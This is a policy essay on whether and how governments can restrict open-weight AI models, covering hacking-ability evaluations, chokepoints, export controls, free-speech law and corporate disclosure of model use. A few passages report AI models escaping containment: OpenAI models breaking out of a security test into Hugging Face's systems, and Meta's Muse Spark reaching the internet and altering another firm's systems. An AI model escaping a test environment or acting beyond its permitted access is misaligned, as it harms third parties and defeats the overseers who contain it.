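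Other developers soon passed GLM-5.2. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, scoring 32% on the test, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

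The September assessments confirmed that the new model was a serious advance. On the 17th, CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On the 29th, Fasano and colleagues concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. According to them, Mythos Preview had been announced five months earlier. Five months is a short time to repair the world's software, even with 10,000 flaws already identified.

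GLM-5.3 had not necessarily caught up with Mythos Preview in every respect. Barry measured a lag of six to seven months, and counting back that far from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. The two findings are compatible because a model can acquire the same kind of ability as another without being equally good at using it. Estimates of the lag also depend on what the tests cover. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on its short hacking tasks, whereas CAISI found a gap of about eight months across all the abilities it measured, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

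These months are the last chance to restrict publication. AISI describes the release of a highly capable hacking model as a persistent and irreversible risk. But it also counts permanence among the benefits of open weights, because users can depend on the model remaining available. Fasano and colleagues likewise accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems. Stopping publication would keep the model from these users as well as from attackers.

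### When old copies lose their value

Being unable to recall a model may seem to matter less as time passes, because better models keep appearing and people move on to them, until hardly anybody wants the old one. In 2023, for example, LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in its developers' comparison, and senators worried about its misuse. By 2026 it was far behind models that anyone could download legally.

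The argument works best where users compete. A company whose rivals have better coding assistants has little reason to keep an old one. The same can be true of hacking. If defenders use a newer model to find the flaws that an old model could exploit, and everyone installs the fixes, the old model becomes much less useful to attackers. This is the strongest argument for letting abilities spread after a delay, because the lag between hosted and open-weight models gives defenders time to find and fix those flaws.

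In practice, many organisations install security updates late or run equipment that no longer receives them. An old model remains dangerous to them until they fix the flaws. Some harmful tasks also do not get harder as technology improves. A model that can produce a convincing sexual image of a real child today will still be able to do it in ten years. If a model can give useful help with a biological weapon, that help will remain useful after better models are released.

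Older or weaker models can also be cheap enough to make up for some of their faults. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

People who keep an old copy can also improve it. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Zhipu announced it two months after releasing the earlier model. Few people could match that, because Zhipu had its own specialists and computing power. But a well-funded group with GLM-5.2's weights could train them further, and a ban on GLM-5.3 alone would not prohibit this.

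An old model usually loses its value because a better one has become available, and the better one may be more dangerous than the old one. If officials prevented the publication of better models, the old ones would remain the best that anyone could run privately, and people would have more reason to keep them.

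## Where a ban on a published model can still take effect

Nobody can recall a published model, but most of its users rely on a company to supply or run it, and a government can give that company orders. Policy writers use the term "chokepoint" for a firm or facility that many users depend on. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For bans in general, the right chokepoints depend on the model's size and on whom the government wants to stop.

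### The developer, before publication

Before release, the developer usually has the only copies of the weights. A government could order the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities and get approval before publishing. Companies with staff and property in the country would mostly comply. Foreign developers could ignore the order, and an approved model might become more dangerous when other people fine-tune it.

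Approval could also come in degrees. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that how widely a developer releases each model should depend on a risk assessment, rather than on a simple choice between open and closed. For example, a company might give vetted universities the weights six months before publishing them.

Officials currently have several months' warning of new abilities in open models, because closed models tend to have them first. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, observed that the abilities of closed models are good indicators of what open ones will later be able to do.

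By August 2026 the American government had a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but it apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) objects to this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, citing a case at Meta. During security testing, a testing contractor's mistake let Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently have exempted it from the review. That exemption is hard to defend, because publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than hosting it.

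### Download sites, cloud companies and app stores

A government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete a published model and refuse new uploads of it. This would affect ordinary users quickly, because much AI software downloads weights from the site automatically. But the model would still circulate elsewhere, as LLaMA did after Meta's takedown requests.

A government could also order cloud companies to stop offering the model as a ready-made service, the way Fireworks offers DeepSeek's models. The companies could easily comply, and it would be easy for officials to check because the companies advertise which models they serve. In 2026 the US government considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but favours placing duties on the firms that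 provide access to them.

Cloud companies would find it much harder to stop customers from running their own copies on rented machines. They would have to find out what is on those machines, and hospitals and law firms rent them on the understanding that nobody will look. Scanning for known files would miss most compressed or fine-tuned versions. Making cloud companies liable would give them a reason to investigate, but also to turn away any customer who seemed risky.

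Apple and Google could remove apps that use a banned model from their stores. This would make the model harder to reach for people who only use AI on their phones, though they could still open a chatbot's website, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store.

### How much hardware a model needs

Enforcing a ban through cloud companies is useful only for models that people cannot run at home. To run a model at a good speed, a computer has to hold all of the model's weights in fast memory. If each weight is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 15 GB, and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB.

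The table also applies this to three real models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) gives the size of Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI published in October, and the Atlantic Council gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The figures cover only the weights, and a model needs some extra memory to run.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold it |
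|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One desktop graphics card with 24 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | Two data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | Four of these chips |
| A large model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | One server with eight of these chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three of these servers |

Anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 at full speed therefore has to own or rent data-centre equipment. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the hardware for the most capable models can cost millions of dollars. Relatively few organisations have such equipment, so officials could inspect them or require them to keep records. By contrast, a model with 30 billion weights runs on a graphics card that many people bought for gaming. Officials cannot inspect all their homes, so they would probably discover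 the model only while investigating something else.

The boundary between the two is blurry because a patient user can keep most of the weights in slower, cheaper memory and wait longer for each answer. This works best with a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. Beam, for example, uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion weights at a time. A slow model might be good enough for a criminal who needs one answer, though it would be useless for a busy customer-service desk.

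Small models also improve, partly because developers distil large ones into them. If an ability that now requires a trillion weights later fits into 30 billion, controlling data centres will no longer contain it.

### Government purchasing and regulated companies

A government can refuse to buy products that contain a particular model without forbidding anyone else to use it. Zhou describes two American proposals of this kind, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on those models. An American company that built its product on a Chinese model could therefore lose its government customers.

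The Senate's defence bill covers only the Defense Department but is more explicit about altered copies. Section 1651 would prohibit models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and any model "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. For example, the ban would cover Nvidia's compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, even though Nvidia is American, because the weights came from Zhipu.

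Contractors would have a strong reason to obey, because they could lose their contracts if they lied. But a contractor may not know which model is inside a tool it bought, and a company with no government customers could ignore both rules.

Regulators could give similar orders to banks, hospitals and power companies. These organisations already keep records and admit inspectors, so a bank told to remove a model from its chatbot would probably comply. Some would act before receiving an order. Zhou expects federal suppliers and regulated firms to use fewer Chinese models even without a general ban. A startup with six employees and no regulator would have little reason to change.

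### Chip supply

Governments can also restrict the chips that developers need to train their next models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that chips are scarce and physically traceable, whereas copying software costs almost nothing. It concludes that computing power is the only thing a government can realistically control.

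The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting computers in other countries.

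Chip controls miss smuggled chips and those that China makes itself. Developers can also partly make up for a shortage of chips by distilling other companies' models, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. The controls have no effect on weights that are already public.

### The American debate over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked Kimi K3 third among all models and another ranked it second. Before the weights were out, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building a platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said before the release that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were "on the table".

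Uren quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, who doubted that distillation explained K3's strong performance. Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models.

The options under discussion included export controls, liability for hosts and a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Within days, on 22 July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter against cutting off access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

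Two days later, a larger group of companies defended open weights in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its more than 230 signers include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, although Axios had just reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

By 15 October the government had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation or banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market. No official had fully explained why, but industry pressure probably contributed. MacCarthy thinks a campaign led by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies helped keep open models out of the safety review.

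Developers had also begun to defend their models against distillation. In October Anthropic said its new safeguards meant distillers could extract 90% to 99% less of its models' reasoning. David Sacks suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. Moonshot had meanwhile published K3's weights, so a ban could no longer keep the model from anyone willing to break the law.

### Export rules and the Entity List

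American export law has never done much to restrict published weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which created an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The category covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computer operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It could even apply to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on certain American chips, as the National Law Review explained.

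A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but would not have needed one after posting them online for everyone. That seems backwards if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands. The exemption follows a general principle of export law that published information is not controlled.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 regulation formally abolished the category for weights, so the department no longer has an export control written specifically for them. The June order against Anthropic's models relied on other provisions.

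Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3. The law behind the list allows the government to restrict exports to listed foreign companies and people, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). American suppliers would need a licence to send controlled chips or software to Moonshot, but downloading the free weights does not involve sending Moonshot anything. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet in July 2026 Hugging Face was running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware.

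A listing would still make it harder for Moonshot to get equipment for its next model, and cautious American companies might stop using the current one. But a rule extending such restrictions to many companies that a listed firm owns is suspended until 10 January 2027, so subsidiaries may be able to buy what their parent cannot. Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot, which would end paid access. Their effect on free downloads is less clear.

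### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a rule that requires permission to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that block speech before it is published. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, as Lawfare recounts.

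Developers can argue that weights deserve the same protection. But programmers write source code that other people can read, whereas nobody can understand a model's billions of weights by reading them. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and could not make it broader than necessary. The essay accepts that its view of models is contestable and that governments could still regulate AI systems.

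In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In other areas, such protections have included short deadlines for officials and quick access to a court. A ban limited to models that fail a test for help with biological weapons would be easier to defend than a ban on every model from China, because it would target a specific danger. Limits on government purchasing and on chips are easier still to defend, since they leave developers free to publish.

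### China's draft controls

China can stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, which the United States cannot do. Webster is certain that Beijing has this power and infers that it considered the release of Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers abroad, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. But in July President Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as openness, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them.

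On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

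Like the American rule of 2025, the draft does not regulate weights once they are public. But simplified licensing implies that some new open releases would need a licence, which would let officials examine a model before anyone else could download it. Because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, such a check could affect the world's supply more than an American ban on using them. However, the check would serve China's interests, which may not include preventing every danger that worries other governments.

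### The case for mandatory testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 27 July, after people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In the statement, Anthropic denies ever advocating one and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which it could do whether or not it published the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and open weights do add to those risks. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

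Amodei instead wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In June he had also called for governments to be able to block models that fail, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. He accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, and thinks a shared fear of biological weapons might make that possible.

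The best argument for testing before release is that some harms are much quicker to cause than to prevent. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. A software company can send out a security update within days, but there is no comparably fast way to make people immune to a new virus.

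Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves and measure what it can do without them, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would then be judging the model that a criminal would use, which answers the objection that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Mishcon de Reya raises the more practical concern that a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It thinks weaker models should be exempt, but it doesn't want AI companies alone to set the threshold.

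### The case for leaving weights open

The companies mainly argue in their letter that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without depending on a leading developer or paying it for every task. If only a few closed models were available, one company's failure could affect everyone who relied on it. Researchers have a similar worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

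Restrictions could also help foreign competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs raised prices and reduced innovation at home while Chinese cars gained ground elsewhere. An essay in Just Security argues that if the United States restricted its own open-weight developers, governments and universities around the world would build on Chinese models instead. Another warns that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access but do little about misuse at home.

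The letter also claims that openness makes AI safer because more people can look for flaws. Open-source software does become safer this way when maintainers fix the flaws people find and users install the new version. Researchers can find a dangerous ability in a published model, but they cannot remove it from other people's copies. Amodei rejects the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants testing to settle the question.

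Defenders sometimes need an open-weight model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because it resembled hacking. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. A hosted model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders, which Mishcon de Reya favours, could have solved part of the problem. But Hugging Face needed help immediately, and it could use GLM-5.2 without asking permission.

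Many participants in this debate would profit from winning it. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with free ones. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Microsoft rents out servers to run them on.

### Does an imperfect ban achieve anything?

The journalist Tony Peng argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy, who opposes a general ban but wants to outlaw models that fail safety tests, replies that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, even though criminals disobey. Gun laws are a poor comparison, because police can't confiscate every copy of a file the way they can confiscate a gun. Laws against child pornography are a closer comparison, because they keep the images off mainstream websites and make possession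 risky, even though they haven't eliminated them.

MacCarthy also claims that attackers would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a major cloud service. This is partly right for a model as large as Kimi K3, because few people own the hardware to run it, though others could rent it in another country. It is wrong for a model that fits on a desktop graphics card, since people can share the file by BitTorrent and run it at home.

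A ban would almost certainly reduce use by law-abiding firms. A startup has customers, investors and lawyers who would object to an illegal model, and a large company has even more to lose. Whether that reduction is useful depends on the danger the ban is meant to address. If officials fear that a Chinese model contains hidden flaws, or that American industry is becoming dependent on it, they mainly need law-abiding firms to stop using it, so the ban could achieve most of its purpose even if criminals ignored it.

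Stopping honest companies from using a model does little to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons. A ban might deter an unskilled attacker who relied on an easy download or a cheap hosting service. Mishcon de Reya expects restrictions to make attacks harder for such people, but to do very little against anyone able to train or steal a model. Honest companies would lose a tool for defending themselves, as Hugging Face would have in July if a ban had been in force.

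Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments would ban open-weight AI if criminals used it to cause billions of dollars in damage, long before the internet collapsed. The criminals would already have the model by then, but a ban could still make that model harder to run on a large scale and prevent the release of more dangerous models.

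## Finding out which models companies use

To enforce a ban on a model, or to decide whether one is worthwhile, a government needs to know who uses the model. Nobody has a complete list of users, because hosts keep their customer records private, deployers usually have no duty to publish which models they use, and a company that runs free model weights on its own machines need not tell anyone. Researchers and officials therefore rely on partial measures of use, which miss different groups of users.

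### Downloads, traffic, spending, surveys and public records

Download counts are the easiest figures to get. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This is not a share of all AI use, because people use hosted models without downloading them. Download counts also don't show whether an engineer tried a model for an afternoon or a company built a product on it.

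Model-routing services can measure actual use. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models and records the number of tokens. In October its three most popular models were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). But like Vercel's gateway, OpenRouter attracts customers who compare models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run models themselves. Token counts also give more weight to some kinds of work, since a coding agent reading a large program uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question about a refund.

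These rankings influence policy anyway. Telecom Live's *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns* cites the positions of Chinese models on Hugging Face and OpenRouter as evidence that they dominate worldwide. In an April letter to the maker of the coding tool Cursor, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads had reportedly grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Their source was a Medium blog post. Nobody can measure the world's AI workloads without data from private servers, so the figure deserves little weight.

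Spending data capture large contracts for hosted models well but understate the use of cheap models. In March 2026, Cursor charged a tenth as much per token for its Composer 2 model as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A company that split its tokens equally between the two would have spent only 9% of its money on Composer 2. Free weights are even harder to find in spending data, because the company that uses them pays for its own chips and electricity or rents machines from a cloud provider, and the bill may not list a model.

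Business surveys, such as Mozilla's, can reach companies that run models privately, but the person answering may not know which model is inside a product the company bought. Results also depend on which companies are surveyed. The survey that Y Combinator cited in July covered startups, which may be more willing than banks to try an unfamiliar model to save money.

Public records can also show which models companies use. A job advertisement may list experience with Qwen, published code may name the model it calls, and a tender may specify one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that congressional investigators found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. Unlike download counts, these records can link a particular organisation to a particular model. But tenders and advertisements show what an organisation plans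 to do, and most companies keep their products' code private. A search of public records therefore finds mainly organisations that are open about their choices, and cannot show how many use a model in total.

### What three companies told Congress

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, the short-term rental platform; DoorDash, the food delivery company; and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

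Two of the three companies had attracted attention through their own leaders' statements. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by one of its founders. A company whose executives never discuss its models would not attract attention this way.

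Airbnb runs altered versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". That may be true even with this use of Qwen, but nobody outside the company can check it without knowing how much AI work Airbnb does in total.

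DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a study of payments to Alibaba or Moonshot would have missed both companies, even though Airbnb's Qwen models handle hundreds of thousands of tasks a day.

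The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's estimates support that comparison only for the embedded model, because a model that can be replaced almost immediately is unlike a network of thousands of radio masts. The chairmen are more convincing when they argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because companies can rename models and build them into other products. They also accept that companies have good reasons to use Chinese models. In July the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) listed lower costs, easier customisation and less dependence on a few providers.

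Three companies cannot represent the whole economy, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Reuters had already reported that Thomson Reuters uses a retrained version of Qwen on its own infrastructure, and that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Asking companies for documents produces much better information than counting downloads, but Congress could not survey the economy at three companies every seven months.

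### How a developer identified the model inside Composer 2

An outsider can sometimes identify a model without the company's help, as happened with Cursor. On 19 March 2026 its maker, Anysphere, released Composer 2, a programming model, and advertised its "frontier-level coding intelligence". Anysphere said it had further trained an existing base model, but didn't say which one.

A developer known as Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* explains that Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that displays a computer's outgoing messages before passing them on. One request contained the model's identifier, "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "kimi-k2p5" pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released in January, and "rl" stood for reinforcement learning,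 in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Fynn's post about this drew 2.6 million views.

An identifier is weak evidence by itself, because a company can name its models whatever it likes. But Anysphere confirmed the origin the same day. Lee Robinson, who runs its developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. The company quickly blocked the method Fynn had used, as it had with the previous version of Composer.

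Accounts differ on who made the discovery. The Decoder credits employees of Moonshot, but VentureBeat and the committees' letter credit an independent developer, and VentureBeat describes the method in detail.

Moonshot did not object to Anysphere's use of the model. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated the Cursor team and said they used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat points out that Anysphere may still have broken a requirement in Kimi's licence to credit the model.

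Anysphere has since been more open. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after comparing candidates on how well they predicted Anysphere's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing information and how efficiently they ran. Cursor also named Kimi K2.5 when it announced Composer 2.5. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, Anysphere had told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

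Fynn succeeded because Cursor runs on the customer's computer and sent the model's real name from there. Anysphere could have had Cursor send a meaningless name and translated it on its own servers. An Airbnb guest would probably have learned nothing from a proxy, because the guest's browser contacts Airbnb, and Airbnb then contacts the model in traffic the guest can't see. To identify a model hidden in this way, an outsider has to study its answers.

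### What an AI bill of materials would list

The House committees want suppliers to say what is in their products. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other AI components in a product and their origins. A bill of materials for Composer 2 might contain the following:

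| Entry | Composer 2 | Who knows it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot in Beijing | Anysphere | Compare the two models' weights or answers |
| Later training | More training on code, then reinforcement learning | Anysphere | Inspect its training records |
| Training data | Anysphere's code collection and Moonshot's original data | Each developer, for its own part | Hardly at all without the developers' help |
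| Licence | A modified MIT licence that allows commercial use | Moonshot and Anysphere | Read the published licence |
| Host | Fireworks | Anysphere and Fireworks | Inspect contracts and server records |

Each supplier would fill in its own part of the list and pass it on. If a software company put Composer 2 into a product for banks, it would add its own entry to the list it received from Anysphere. If Anysphere left Kimi off the list, neither the software company nor the banks would know. Moonshot has little reason to fill in an American form, so Anysphere would have to copy what it could from Moonshot's public documents.

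The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program with the supplier and version of each. The NTIA set out its minimum contents in 2021. That December, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of products used to record their activity. Companies with accurate lists could search them for Log4j, while others had to examine their products one by one. Software tools can produce much of the list automatically, because programmers normally declare the components that their code loads.

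AI models are harder to list reliably than software components. A tool can recognise an unchanged software component by its hash, but fine-tuning changes the hash of a model's weights. A software flaw also usually affects known versions, and a numbered update fixes it. But if researchers found a hidden fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers could learn from a list only that Composer 2 was built on that model and might share the fault. Testing would be needed to show whether Anysphere's training had removed it. Companies also replace the model behind an online product without selling the customer anything new, so they would have to keep updating the list.

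Distillation makes a model's origins less clear. American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. A product built on K3 might therefore have to list an American model as well as a Chinese one. But Moonshot would be unlikely to declare training that broke Anthropic's terms of use.

### The disclosure rule under discussion

In November 2026 the Treasury Department and the White House's science and technology office were discussing a simpler requirement for companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, which could not establish whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on Chinese models through publicity, without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

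The framework for the administration's voluntary safety review explicitly rules out using the review to restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

How much the public would learn depends on the rule's wording. Airbnb might comply with one sentence saying that it uses Qwen, without revealing what it uses the model for or how often. A rule that covered only companies running Chinese models themselves would exempt a business that used Cursor, even if Composer 2 wrote most of that business's code. If the rule covered every product with a Chinese model inside, businesses would need accurate information from all their suppliers, and Cursor's customers did not have that in March.

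### Objections to disclosure

Some companies would find it much harder than others to keep an accurate list. DoorDash counted its 25 model families when Congress asked, but a small firm that buys all its software may not know which models it contains. A threshold like DoorDash's $5,000 would spare companies from reporting every experiment, but it would miss some important uses, because a small model can screen job applicants or approve refunds very cheaply.

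Companies may also want to keep their choice of base model secret from competitors. VentureBeat suggests that Anysphere had a different motive, since investors valued it at $29.3 billion as an AI research company and might have been less impressed by a product built on someone else's model. Anysphere later named the model and published a detailed account of its training, so the secret can't have been vital. A company with a stronger case for secrecy could give a regulator or customer a list of the models it uses in confidence.

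The objection about stigma is harder to answer. When the chairmen announced their investigation, they attacked Airbnb and Anysphere for building products on "Chinese Communist AI models", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper and is likely to take Beijing's side, but American companies do have reason to fear a label that customers will read as an accusation.

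A label based on country can also mislead customers about risk. The House committees accept that running Qwen in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. An American model on a badly secured server might put the same data in more danger, but the company using it would not have to disclose anything.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, responds that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Such a fault is in the weights, so moving the model to an American server does not remove it. The risk of such faults is a good reason to disclose where a model came from, but the same reason applies to any model with a known fault. A rule covering models from every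 country would carry less stigma and tell officials much more about which models companies use.

Companies might also make false declarations, and they gain more by lying when the stigma is greater. Anysphere kept quiet about Kimi even though using it was legal and authorised, and Fynn found out only because the company had left the model's name visible. Penalties would deter few companies unless officials could detect lies, for example by inspecting servers, testing products and protecting whistleblowers. Still, a false written statement could expose a company to lawsuits from customers and investors, which makes lying riskier than silence is now.

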